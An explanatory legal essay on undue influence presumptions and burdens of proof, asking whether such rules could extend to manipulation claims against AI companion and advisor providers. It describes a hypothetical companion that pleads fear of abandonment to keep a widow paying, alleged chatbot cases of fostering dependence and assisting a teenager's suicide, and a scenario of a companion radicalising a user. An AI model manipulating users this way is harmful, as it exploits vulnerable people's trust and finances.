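# Shifting the burden of proof for manipulation claims against AI providers

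## Undue influence, presumptions and the burden of proof

A court can undo a gift, will or contract for undue influence if another person influenced the giver or signer so much that the decision was not truly their own. English courts of equity, which supplemented the stricter rules of the common law, developed the doctrine, and courts in the United States, Australia and elsewhere adopted it. Its most distinctive feature is how it assigns the burden of proof. A person who alleges a wrong normally has to prove it, but when someone gains a great deal from a person who trusted and depended on them, a court may presume that they abused that trust and require them to explain the gain. Courts have applied this presumption to lawyers, doctors, religious superiors, parents and carers. The same reasoning might extend to companies that provide AI companions and AI advisors, because people confide in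 these systems or rely on them for guidance, but no legal system is known to have adopted this as a settled rule.

### A housemate inherits everything

The facts of *Robinson v. Gutierrez* (2023), a California Court of Appeal case, are ordinary. In 2015 Gwyneth Robinson wanted a housemate who could help her when needed. An acquaintance's sister, Elvira Gutierrez, moved in, cleaned, did the laundry and drove Robinson where she had to go. Gutierrez received free room and board but no money. Nearly three years later Robinson made her a joint owner of the house, and the next month, while in hospital, told an attorney to draw up a trust and a will leaving Gutierrez everything. Robinson signed both at home on October 18, 2018 and died ten days later. Her late brother's children, who would have inherited if there had been no will, went to court.

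Robinson may have given Gutierrez a house to thank her for her company, or Gutierrez may have used Robinson's dependence on her to get it. Robinson was dead and could not say which was true, so much depended on who would lose if the evidence could not settle it. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, a term that covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to bring some evidence on a point or lose on it. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, so the party who bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

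The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof and is how convinced the court has to be. Most civil claims require a preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, meaning that the point is more likely true than not. American courts require clear and convincing evidence on some questions, and usually explain that standard as high probability.

A presumption is a rule that treats one fact as established once a party has proved certain other facts, until the opponent answers it. In the textbook example, proof that someone mailed a letter counts as proof that it arrived. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that the addressee may answer it with evidence that the letter did not arrive.

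In the Robinson case, the judge applied the preponderance standard after a three-day trial, found insufficient evidence of undue influence, and ruled for Gutierrez. The appeal court held that a statutory presumption applied to her as Robinson's carer, so she had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the gift was not the product of fraud or undue influence. The court reversed the judgment and sent the case back to be decided on that basis, which meant the result could change without any new testimony.

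Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that undue influence produced the will. If the relatives bear the burden of persuasion, they lose. They also lose if Gutierrez bears it on a preponderance, since there is a 60 percent chance that undue influence did not produce the will. But if she must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, 60 percent is probably not enough. Courts avoid fixing a number for that standard. If it were 75 percent, the relatives would win whenever the chance of undue influence exceeded 25 percent. Shifting the burden of persuasion therefore changes only evenly balanced cases if the standard remains a preponderance, but it changes many more if the standard also rises. Evenly balanced cases may not be rare, though, when the best witness is dead or the decisive conversations took place in private.

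### Actual and presumed undue influence

A claimant can establish actual undue influence by proving the conduct itself, such as a threat or a campaign of pressure. Alternatively, the claimant can rely on presumed undue influence by proving circumstances from which a court will infer abuse. *Undue Influence* (2002), a note on how the doctrine affects banks and solicitors, explains that in a presumed case the complainant must prove the relationship and a disadvantageous transaction, but not the act of influencing.

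The wrong is the same either way, and only the proof differs. But legal systems define the wrong differently on causation, which matters a good deal in practice. The same note reports an English Court of Appeal decision that a complainant need not show that she would have refused without the influence. The Restatement (Third) of Property, a summary of American law by the judges, academics and practitioners of the American Law Institute, defines the wrong as influence that overcame the donor's free will and caused a transfer the donor would not otherwise have made. Under the American definition, the claim fails if the donor would have made the gift anyway.

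### The English test

The leading modern authority in England is the House of Lords' decision in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), which covered eight appeals. In each, a wife had charged her share of the home to a bank as security for the debts of her husband or his company, and later said that she had signed under his undue influence. Seven of the appeals arose from banks' attempts to enforce the charge, and the eighth from a wife's claim for damages against the solicitor who had advised her. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the other judges supported, restated the doctrine from first principles.

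Lord Nicholls began from the ordinary rule that whoever alleges undue influence must prove it. The claimant's next step is to show that she placed trust and confidence in the other party, or that the other party acquired ascendancy over her. The type of relationship does not settle this, because a bank does not normally stand in that position towards its customer but exceptionally may. The principle also covers the exploitation of a vulnerable person, so trust is not the only possible basis. Lord Nicholls noted that judges had also used words such as reliance, dependence, domination and control, but thought none of them covered every case.

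For a few relationships the claimant can skip this step. Courts presume that a parent has influence over a child, a guardian over a ward, a trustee over a beneficiary, a solicitor over a client and a doctor over a patient. The defendant cannot rebut this presumption, but can still dispute whether the influence was abused. Husband and wife are not on the list, because it is not unusual for a wife to give her husband large benefits out of affection.

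The claimant must then show a transaction that calls for explanation, one that the relationship does not readily account for. Lord Nicholls relied on the Court of Appeal's 1887 decision in *Allcard v Skinner*, which required a gift too large to be explained by friendship, relationship, charity or the other motives on which ordinary people act. Without this requirement, a court would have to presume that every Christmas present from a child to a parent and every reasonable legal fee resulted from abuse, and he thought the law would deserve ridicule for that.

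Earlier judges had called this requirement "manifest disadvantage", and the phrase had caused difficulty in cases like those before the House. A wife who guarantees her husband's business debts gets nothing in return, so in a narrow sense she is worse off, but if the business supports the family, she has good reason to keep it going. Lord Nicholls preferred to ask whether the transaction called for explanation, and concluded that a guarantee of this kind ordinarily does not. A document that is unremarkable between spouses may therefore be suspicious between a client and her solicitor.

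Once the claimant has proved both things, the evidential burden shifts. The other party must produce evidence against the inference that he put his own interests first, and the greater the disadvantage to the vulnerable person, the more convincing his explanation must be. In *Bainbrigge v Browne* (1881), which Lord Nicholls used as an illustration, an impoverished father got his inexperienced children to use their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts. There was no direct evidence of pressure, but the father did not appear in court to explain himself, and the children won.

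In England, the burden of persuasion does not shift. The House of Lords treated the presumption as a tool for reasoning about facts during a trial, and compared it to the rule in accident cases that lets a court infer carelessness from the accident itself (a barrel does not usually fall out of a warehouse window unless someone was careless). At the end of the trial the judge weighs all the evidence, and the claimant must still have proved her case. If the transaction looked innocuous, she can still win without the presumption by proving that the other party abused her trust.

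*Etridge* remains the starting point. Hill's *Undue Influence* (2025) lists it among the most prominent reviews of the subject, along with a 2022 Privy Council decision and the UK Supreme Court's June 2025 decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank*.

### Why presume anything?

*Allcard v Skinner* is also the usual source for the policy behind the presumption. Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and over several years gave almost all her property to its lady superior, Miss Skinner. The order's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. She left in 1879 and sued in 1885 for the return of what remained. None of the judges thought that Miss Skinner had behaved badly or kept any of the property for herself. They nevertheless held that the presumption applied and that Miss Skinner could not have rebutted it. Miss Allcard lost only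 because she had waited so long to sue.

Lord Justice Cotton explained that in such cases the court intervenes on grounds of public policy, to prevent the abuse of a relationship, and does not need to find that the recipient did anything wrong. Lord Justice Lindley added that the doctrine protects people from others, not from their own folly. Cotton's explanation fits poorly with Lord Nicholls's, in which the presumption is a way of inferring that the defendant did behave unfairly. If the presumption is such an inference, it is justified only so far as defendants in these cases usually did behave unfairly, whereas a court can defend it as a precaution against abuse even where many of the people it catches are honest.

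The High Court of Australia applied the precaution in *Johnson v Buttress* (1936). An elderly widower with little education and no business experience had transferred his house, his only substantial asset, to a relative of his late wife who had been kind to him. He had no independent adviser, and the court set the transfer aside. Justice Dixon explained that some relationships, such as solicitor and client, raise the presumption by themselves, while in others the claimant must prove the influence from the facts, as Buttress's son had done. The recipient then has to show that the donor acted independently and understood the gift well.

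In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court of Australia went further without relying on a presumption. A 67-year-old property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars met a 36-year-old woman online and brought her to Australia to marry him. Days before the wedding, when her family had arrived and her dress had been made, he told her he would not marry her unless she signed a financial agreement. An independent solicitor told her that the terms were terrible and that she should not sign. She signed anyway, and signed a similar agreement after the wedding. The court set both agreements aside, and a majority of the judges found undue influence, among other grounds. The majority declined to revive an old presumption for engaged couples and relied on the trial judge's findings that she depended on him and had no real choice.

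### The American test

American courts use similar elements under different names. *Toward a New Generation of "Caregiver Statutes"* (McWilliam, 2024) explains that courts generally presume undue influence if the person contesting a will proves that the testator had a confidential relationship with the alleged influencer and that there were suspicious circumstances around the gift.

The Restatement recognises three kinds of confidential relationship. In a fiduciary relationship, the law already imposes a duty of loyalty, as it does on an attorney. In a reliant relationship, the donor was accustomed to being guided by the other's advice. A dominant-subservient relationship may exist, for instance, between a carer and a weakened patient. The Restatement's open-ended list of suspicious circumstances includes the donor's weakened condition, secrecy or haste in preparing the document, a change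 in the donor's attitude to others because of the relationship, and a disposition that a reasonable person would regard as unnatural or unfair, such as the abrupt disinheritance of a faithful relative.

States add their own variations. According to a California decision excerpted by Alexi, a legal research service, that state's common-law presumption requires a confidential relationship, active participation in getting the document prepared or signed, and an undue benefit. The presumption would not apply to a carer who merely knew about the will, but it might if the carer rang the lawyer. The English test does not require active participation.

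### California's rule for carers

The confidential relationship is often hard to prove, because doing so means reconstructing years of private life between two people, one of whom is usually dead. California's legislature removed the need to prove it for certain recipients. It acted after a 1992 newspaper report about James Gunderson, an attorney who had written himself into his elderly clients' estate plans and obtained millions. The 1993 statute dealt mainly with people who draft such documents. In 1997 the legislature added carers, reasoning that they often work alone and are in a position to take advantage.

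Under the current California Probate Code section 21380, a court presumes that a gift in a will or similar instrument is the product of fraud or undue influence if it goes to the person who drafted the document or to the carer ("care custodian") of a dependent adult. The presumption applies to a carer if the donor signed during the period of care, or within 90 days before or after it. A related provision covers a carer who marries or moves in with the dependent adult, if the gift follows within six months. The rule also covers gifts to the carer's relatives, cohabitants and employees.

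A carer can rebut the presumption by clear and convincing evidence, but a drafter cannot rebut it. A beneficiary who tries to rebut it and fails pays all the costs of the proceeding, including reasonable attorney's fees.

Section 21382 of the Probate Code exempts most unsurprising gifts: those to relatives within the fourth degree or to a cohabitant (unless the carer's recent marriage or cohabitation removes the exemption), those to charities and public bodies, those made under a court-approved instrument after full disclosure, and those of $5,000 or less from an estate above a minimum size.

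The definition of a carer has caused more difficulty. In *Bernard v. Foley* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that the word covered old friends who helped without pay. Chief Justice George agreed, but asked the legislature to reconsider. He argued that a friend who provides unpaid care for years is less likely to be after the money, and that the relatives have had time to watch the relationship and raise concerns. In 2010, after a study by the California Law Revision Commission, the legislature exempted unpaid carers whose personal relationship with the person began at least 90 days before the care, at least six months before the death, and before any admission to hospice.

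Gutierrez's case then depended on what "unpaid" meant. The trial judge thought that free room and board was not remuneration, since nobody would pay income tax on it. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because Gutierrez could have taken wages and used them to rent a room, and because the legislature had wanted an objective way to tell friends from employees.

A donor can also avoid the presumption in advance, under section 21384 of the Probate Code, by having an independent attorney review the gift. The attorney must counsel the donor, with no heir or beneficiary present, about what the gift will do and whom it will displace, try to find out whether it results from fraud or undue influence, and sign a certificate that it does not. Under section 21370, an attorney who has a legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the beneficiary is not independent. The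 attorney who drafted the document may sign the certificate only if the gift is to a carer.

### How much of the burden moves

American jurisdictions disagree about what the presumption does once it arises, and they did so before any caregiver statute existed. One view, which goes back to the evidence scholar James Bradley Thayer, is that a presumption shifts only the burden of production. It disappears once the opponent produces enough evidence to support a contrary finding, which lawyers describe as a bursting bubble. A later scholar, Edmund Morgan, held that the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, which stays with the opponent even after the opponent produces such evidence.

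Federal Rule of Evidence 301, the general rule for civil cases in the US federal courts, follows Thayer's view. *§ 5.05 Federal Rule 301*, a section of an evidence treatise, recounts that the Supreme Court proposed a rule based on Morgan's view and that Congress rewrote it. As enacted, the rule shifts the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion. To rebut the presumption, a party needs only evidence from which a reasonable jury could find that the presumed fact is untrue. But the rule has limited reach here because most undue influence claims arise under state law, and Rule 302 directs federal courts to apply the state's presumption when state law governs the claim.

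States differ on which burden a presumption of undue influence shifts. Under the Restatement's comment, reproduced in an article on Mondaq, the presumption shifts the burden of producing evidence but expressly leaves the burden of persuasion with the person contesting the gift. Idaho's Supreme Court adopted that comment in 2022, according to the American Law Institute's *Idaho Supreme Court Adopts Property 3d Provision* (2024). Minnesota also shifts only the burden of production, and does so for civil presumptions in general, under the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*.

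Florida's Supreme Court held in 1971 that the presumption of undue influence shifted only the burden of production. The legislature changed this in 2002, after a committee of The Florida Bar proposed legislation. Under the current statute, the presumption shifts the burden of proof because it implements a public policy against the abuse of confidential relationships. A Florida appeals court confirmed in *Hack v. Janes* that presumptions of this class shift the burden of persuasion. The policy reason is close to the one Lord Justice Cotton gave in *Allcard*. Shifting the burden of production may be enough to bring out the evidence, but a legislature that wants to discourage a kind of dealing has reason to make the beneficiary bear the risk that the evidence is inconclusive.

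Suppose Gutierrez had testified that the will was entirely Robinson's idea, and the judge neither believed nor disbelieved her. Under a production-only rule, her testimony would end the presumption. The judge could still draw an inference from the timing and size of the gift, but the relatives would lose if doubt remained. Florida's rule shifts the burden of persuasion to her, so she would lose. California also shifts that burden but requires clear and convincing evidence, so she would need even stronger evidence to win there.

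It is not entirely clear how the states divide. Law professor Reid Weisbord says in *The New Undue Influence*, an ACTEC Foundation podcast for estate lawyers, that most states shift the burden of persuasion, which would put the Restatement in the minority.

### Rebuttal and remedy

The standard way to rebut the presumption is to show that the person made a free and informed choice, usually with evidence of independent advice. Such advice is not required, and it is not always enough. In *Inche Noriah v Shaik Allie Bin Omar* (1929), an elderly woman had given her nephew nearly everything she owned. The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, accepted that a recipient might rebut the presumption in other ways, but it found the advice she had received inadequate. Her lawyer was honest and independent, but he did not know that the gift was nearly all her property,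 and he had not told her that she could leave it to her nephew by will instead.

The House of Lords also cautioned in *Etridge* that a person may understand perfectly what she is doing, because she was well advised, and still be acting under someone's influence. Whether the advice freed her from that influence is a question of fact. *Thorne v Kennedy* is a clear example of advice that was correct and emphatic but failed to do so. In California, by contrast, a properly completed attorney's certificate removes the gift from the statutory presumption, so the attorney's judgment at the time largely replaces the court's judgment later. This gives people certainty but relies on one attorney's assessment.

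If the claimant wins, the usual remedy is to set the transaction aside. The will fails, the recipient returns the property, or the contract no longer binds and each side gives back what it received. Because the remedy is meant to reverse the transaction rather than compensate the claimant, someone who was harmed without giving anything up may have nothing to undo. Delay can also defeat the claim, as it did Miss Allcard's, and so can the transfer of the property to an innocent buyer. Some legislatures have added money remedies. In California, a person who commits undue influence in bad faith is liable for double damages, attorney's fees and costs.

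### What happens in real cases

David Horton and Reid Weisbord, two American law professors, studied whether such reforms change anything. They collected 6,817 probate and trust matters by hand from the California counties of Alameda and San Francisco, and found 175 trial-level cases of alleged undue influence. One hundred of these included at least one feature of what they call the "new undue influence": special presumptions against people such as carers and drafting attorneys, civil claims for elder abuse by undue influence, or requests for double damages and fees.

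Only nine of the cases reached a verdict. Horton says in the ACTEC Foundation podcast that a judge alone decided eight of them, and that the alleged wrongdoer won all eight. Tom Simmons, who reviewed a draft of the study in the online journal Jotwell in 2023, mentions a single win for a claimant. No contestant recovered any of the new enhanced remedies.

California judges must approve most settlements of this kind, so the terms often appear in the court file. The researchers could read the terms of 57 of the 121 settlements, and for each of those 57 they calculated a success rate by dividing the amount the contestant received by the amount a complete victory at trial would have brought. According to Jotwell, the rate averaged 31.5 percent for contestants who relied on the traditional doctrine alone and 51.9 percent for those who also invoked the newer law. The difference was statistically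 significant.

This is good evidence that the newer claims are associated with better settlements. It is weaker evidence about presumptions, since the study's category combines them with double damages and fee awards, either of which would increase a settlement. Contestants with strong facts may also be more likely to use the newer law. Larger payments are not necessarily more just, because the figures cannot distinguish carers who had manipulated someone from carers who were afraid of a trial.

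### The case against, and the defence of caregiver statutes

In *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, Spivack (2010) argues against applying the doctrine to wills at all, partly because it is vague. She argues that courts are looking for a pure free will that does not exist, and uses Aristotle's example of a sailor who chooses to throw his cargo overboard in a storm, though he would never otherwise do so. Without a workable line between influence and undue influence, she says, judges and juries rely on their own ideas of a natural heir, which means the family. She also argues that the presumption is very hard to rebut once it has arisen, citing a dissenting Delaware judge's worry that people who have to prove the absence of undue influence will rarely succeed.

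Spivack tests her argument on a case that seems to count strongly against it. Roger Jacobs befriended Rose Lakatosh, an isolated elderly woman in Pennsylvania, and visited her at least daily. He obtained a power of attorney and a will leaving him all but $1,000 of a $268,000 estate. He then used the power of attorney to transfer more than $128,000 to himself and a girlfriend while Lakatosh lived in squalor. The court refused to uphold the will. Spivack replies that the undue influence doctrine did nothing for Lakatosh while she was being robbed, that the money went to relatives who had largely abandoned her, and that the will could have failed on other grounds, since Lakatosh was apparently delusional.

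The point about timing is strong for wills but much weaker for gifts and contracts, which a living person can ask a court to undo. The charge of family bias is weaker, because contestants who belonged to the family did no better in Horton and Weisbord's data than those who did not. The eight straight wins for alleged wrongdoers do not suggest that the presumption is nearly impossible to rebut, though eight trials are very few, and some may not have involved a presumption.

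Legislatures have mostly answered the complaint about vagueness by writing more precise rules, and caregiver statutes are the main example. Idaho, Missouri, Nevada, Rhode Island and Illinois have versions of California's statute. McWilliam defends these statutes by arguing that a defined relationship leaves judges less room for prejudice than an open inquiry into who dominated whom. Critics object that the statutes penalise gratitude, and that unpaid carers provide about 80 percent of older Americans' long-term care. Defenders reply that the statutes forbid nothing, since they only require the person who knows most about what happened to produce evidence, and a donor who wants to reward a carer can plan for it. Some critics call that planning a waste, because it costs legal fees and few wills are ever challenged (one estimate is 0.5 to 3 percent). McWilliam answers that most wills procured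 by undue influence probably go unchallenged too, in which case only a precaution taken at the time of signing would help.

A precise rule, however, leaves gaps that people can exploit. McWilliam criticises a 2020 California decision in which a friend who lived rent-free with the man she cared for escaped the presumption because free housing did not count as remuneration. *Robinson v. Gutierrez*, a later published opinion, reached the opposite conclusion. The exemption for relatives remains, although a son or daughter who provides the care may have more influence than any employee. Horton (2008), in *California's "Care Custodian" Statute*, accepted that the Law Revision Commission's amendments would greatly improve the law, but complained that the Commission had never questioned the law's premise.

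Defenders of the statutes also point to settlements. Practitioners told McWilliam that abusive carers who face the clear and convincing standard tend to give up before trial. This may explain why several states have almost no appellate decisions, though it is equally possible that few people use the statutes. But an honest carer in California has much the same reasons to settle when she has no certificate, the only other witness is dead, and she will have to pay the other side's attorneys' fees if she fails to prove her innocence.

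## What users must prove today, and where the law already helps them

Users of AI companions and advisors have no settled presumption that shifts the burden of proof to the provider. A user who believes one of these systems manipulated her has to prove it in the ordinary way, against a company that holds much of the evidence. What she must prove depends on the claim, but most claims require her to show what the system said, why that was wrongful, that it caused her to act as she did, and that she suffered a loss the law recognises. Some also require proof of intent.

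An invented case illustrates the difficulties. Anna, a widow, has talked to an AI companion every evening for a year. When she mentions cancelling her subscription, the companion tells her it is frightened of losing her. She keeps it and spends £6,000 on upgrades and virtual gifts over the next six months. Then her daughter finds out, and Anna sues the provider.

### Who holds the evidence

The easiest thing for Anna to prove is what the companion said. Unlike Gwyneth Robinson's private conversations with her housemate, which nobody recorded, Anna's are in writing, and she can copy them from her account unless she or the provider has deleted them. But the transcript doesn't show her the standing instructions the provider gave the model, what the system had stored about her, or whether the provider was testing two versions of the cancellation message on different customers. The provider can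 find all of this out if it kept the records.

Wrongfulness is harder to prove, because a company may lawfully try to keep its customers. In a negligence claim, Anna must show that the provider took less care than a reasonable company would have. In a product liability claim, she must usually show that the product was defective. One odd conversation proves neither, so she would want to know how often the companion answers cancellations this way, whether staff had noticed, and whether a safer design was available. The answers are in the provider's test results and internal messages. A misrepresentation claim requires a false statement, and a court would have to decide whether a program's statement that it is frightened counts as one.

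To prove causation, Anna has to show that something the provider did, such as training the model in a certain way, led to what the companion said, and that what it said led to her spending. The provider holds nearly all the evidence on the first connection. The second depends on Anna's own state of mind, which is hard for her to testify about. She may have been lonely enough to spend the money anyway, and if she is still fond of the companion, she may deny that it influenced her. The provider may know more than she does if it tested the message on thousands of customers and measured how much it raised spending on average, although a court could not tell from an average whether Anna was one of the people affected. English undue influence law is more lenient about this second connection.

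Anna can prove her loss with her bank statements. If she had become ill, she could have used her medical records. The difficulty with loss is usually legal, because courts are reluctant to compensate people for distress alone, and hardly any claim covers wasted time or changed opinions.

American claimants can get many of a company's internal documents through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. But they usually get little until the judge has refused to dismiss the case, and in federal court the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. So Anna would have to give a plausible account of what the company did wrong before she saw the documents that might reveal it.

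### The problem of intent

Fraud normally requires that the defendant knew a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the claimant to rely on it. An email in which the provider's staff planned to exploit lonely customers would be powerful evidence of intent. But quite possibly nobody planned anything. A model trained to produce replies that keep people talking could have learned to plead with departing users without anyone choosing this or noticing it. Anna would then be unable to show that any person intended the manipulation.

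In some areas of law, such as defamation and copyright, liability can depend on a state of mind. Current AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by replacing an employee with software. Two American law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, propose a solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They would treat the program as an agent acting for the people who design, deploy and use it, and would judge its behaviour by objective standards, which do not depend on what anyone was actually thinking.

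Courts can already presume that people intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They can also require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. The people and companies behind an AI program would be responsible if it failed to meet the standard. Ayres and Balkin's guiding principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

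In Anna's case, the court would ask whether the provider could have foreseen that a companion trained this way would plead with lonely people, and whether a reasonable provider would have prevented it. This removes one obstacle, but Anna still needs evidence of what the provider could foresee, and she must also prove causation.

Intent is also useful because it is one way to distinguish manipulation from clumsy kindness. A rule based only on effects might apply to an AI companion that nags a sick man into seeing a doctor. A standard of reasonable care avoids that result, but the parties then have to argue about what care is reasonable for a product with little settled practice. Undue influence law reached a similar position long before AI, since the presumption in *Allcard v Skinner* did not depend on bad intentions.

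### Four scenarios under UK law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the law firm AWO examined whether UK law would help people harmed by AI assistants. *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* (Smakman, 2025) describes the four scenarios they invented. In one, a mental wellbeing assistant seems sympathetic but misses signs that a user is getting worse and does not direct them to professional help. In another, a personal assistant managing someone's purchases and investments makes decisions against their financial interests. In a third, a legal advice assistant linked to a legal centre gives people wrong advice about housing or benefits claims. In the fourth, an AI companion gradually reinforces a user's political leanings until their views become more intolerant.

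The analysis found significant gaps in all four, some because strong protections apply only above a threshold. For example, UK rules treat an assistant as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so a provider that advertises "wellbeing or emotional support" will probably not be covered.

UK data protection law entitles a user to general information about how a company processes her data, but not to an account of how the assistant operated in her case, which she would need in court. In many claims she must also prove that the developer fell below the required standard of care, and hardly anyone can say what that standard is for such new products. For example, if an assistant invents a legal rule, it is unclear whether the developer was careless in failing to stop it.

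Smakman adds that people who trust an assistant may stop checking its suggestions and never notice that anything is wrong. If they do notice, their heavy reliance can weaken their case, because the law may require them to have taken earlier opportunities to limit the damage. Under undue influence law, by contrast, a person who leaves her decisions to a solicitor has a stronger claim against him because she relied on him.

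The scenarios are hypothetical, so they cannot show how often such harm occurs or how a judge would decide a real case. The point about data rights is still convincing because it depends on what the law entitles people to ask for, not on how a judge would rule.

### The American lawsuits

The best-known case about an AI companion ended without a decision on causation. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with chatbots on the company's service, Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the service's design had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence.

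In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output as speech. She also accepted that product liability law could apply to the app where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the alleged facts are true, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death. In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle.

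Under Conway's distinction between design and ideas, a user cannot safely base a manipulation claim only on what a chatbot told her. She has to identify a design choice that produced those words, and the provider has the evidence about design.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot (*Raine v. OpenAI*). Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to confide in it instead of his family and helped him plan his death, and that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. The family had thousands of pages of his conversations, so proving what ChatGPT said was never the main difficulty. In October 2025, they amended the complaint to allege intentional misconduct, arguing that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules about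 conversations on suicide. They were looking for intent in the company's policies, which might reflect a human decision, rather than in the model.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had broken its terms of use, and that he had shown signs of risk long before he used the product. Both sides relied on the same transcript. Even when a complete record establishes what a chatbot said, a jury may still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm.

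Florida has also sued OpenAI. A state is better placed than a family to get evidence early, because Florida's consumer protection statute lets the attorney general subpoena documents and witnesses before filing a case.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI* is about legal advice, and the claimant never used the chatbot. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois in March 2026. According to its complaint, a woman who had settled a disability claim against the insurer asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer was misleading her, fired the lawyer, and then used ChatGPT to draft many filings to try to reopen the case. The insurer alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract, abused the legal process and practised law without a licence. OpenAI said the complaint had no merit.

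The interference claim faces the problem that Ayres and Balkin describe. Interference with a contract ordinarily requires intent, and OpenAI's staff had presumably never heard of this settlement. The woman might have had a more natural complaint, since she was the one who trusted the advice. But she would have had to show that ChatGPT changed her mind about her lawyer, when she was already suspicious enough to ask the question.

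### California's chatbot laws

California has passed two laws that bear on manipulation claims, and neither reverses the burden of proof. SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Someone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. This makes wrongfulness easier to prove, because the plaintiff can point to a specific duty and need not argue about reasonable care. She must still prove the violation, the injury, and that the violation caused the injury.

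AB 316, which took effect at the same time, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A provider can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the law does not give the claimant any evidence.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The European Union has gone much further in helping claimants with proof. Its new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault or intent. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive helps her do so in several ways.

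If the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage. If the claimant establishes a defect and her damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.

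A broader rule deals with technical complexity. If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, but can show that it is likely, the court must presume it. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

How much the broader rule helps depends on the country. Where a claimant wins by showing that something is more likely than not, a presumption that requires her to show it is likely may add very little. It could matter a good deal in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be fully convinced. There the rule works mainly by lowering the claimant's standard of proof, whereas California's statute on carers raises the standard for the other side.

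To rely on these presumptions, the claimant must show a plausible defect and, under the broadest rule, that she cannot reasonably be expected to prove the rest. Unlike in a claim of undue influence, she need not show that she trusted or depended on the provider.

The directive would not help Anna recover her £6,000. It covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data that the claimant did not use for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health, so Anna could claim if the companion had made her clinically depressed. The money she chose to spend is a purely economic loss, which the directive leaves to national law. This is a serious omission for manipulation claims, because undue influence law exists largely to undo gifts and bargains that left someone poorer. The directive also does not cover distress short of a medical condition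 or a change in someone's political views.

The law is also unclear on bad advice. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the older directive that this wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals to the new directive, which explain its purpose, also state that information is not a product. A provider could argue that its advisor's answers are information, like the column, and a user could reply that they came from badly designed software. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that she can show a recurring fault rather than one wrong answer.

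The starting date will cause arguments too. Products placed on the market before that date remain under the older directive, which has none of these presumptions. But providers update their systems constantly, and under the recitals, software counts as newly placed on the market once an update substantially modifies it. A companion that launched in 2025 may therefore come under the new rules after a large enough update.

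In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the link was reasonably likely. For systems that were not high-risk, this presumption would have applied only where the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove.

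The claimant would normally have had to prove the fault and that the output caused her damage. So the directive might have helped Anna show that the provider's training methods led to the companion's plea, but not that the plea led to her spending. Its advantage was that national law would have decided which losses counted, so it could have covered financial losses.

### Europe's rules on manipulation

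Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

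According to the Act's recitals, the provider need not have intended the harm, which is close to what Ayres and Balkin recommend. But the definition includes the hardest question in Anna's case, whether she would have decided differently. Public authorities enforce the ban with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but the Act gives users no right to damages. A user might still rely on a breach in another claim, for instance by arguing that the ban is a safety requirement and that breaching it triggers the presumption of a defect.

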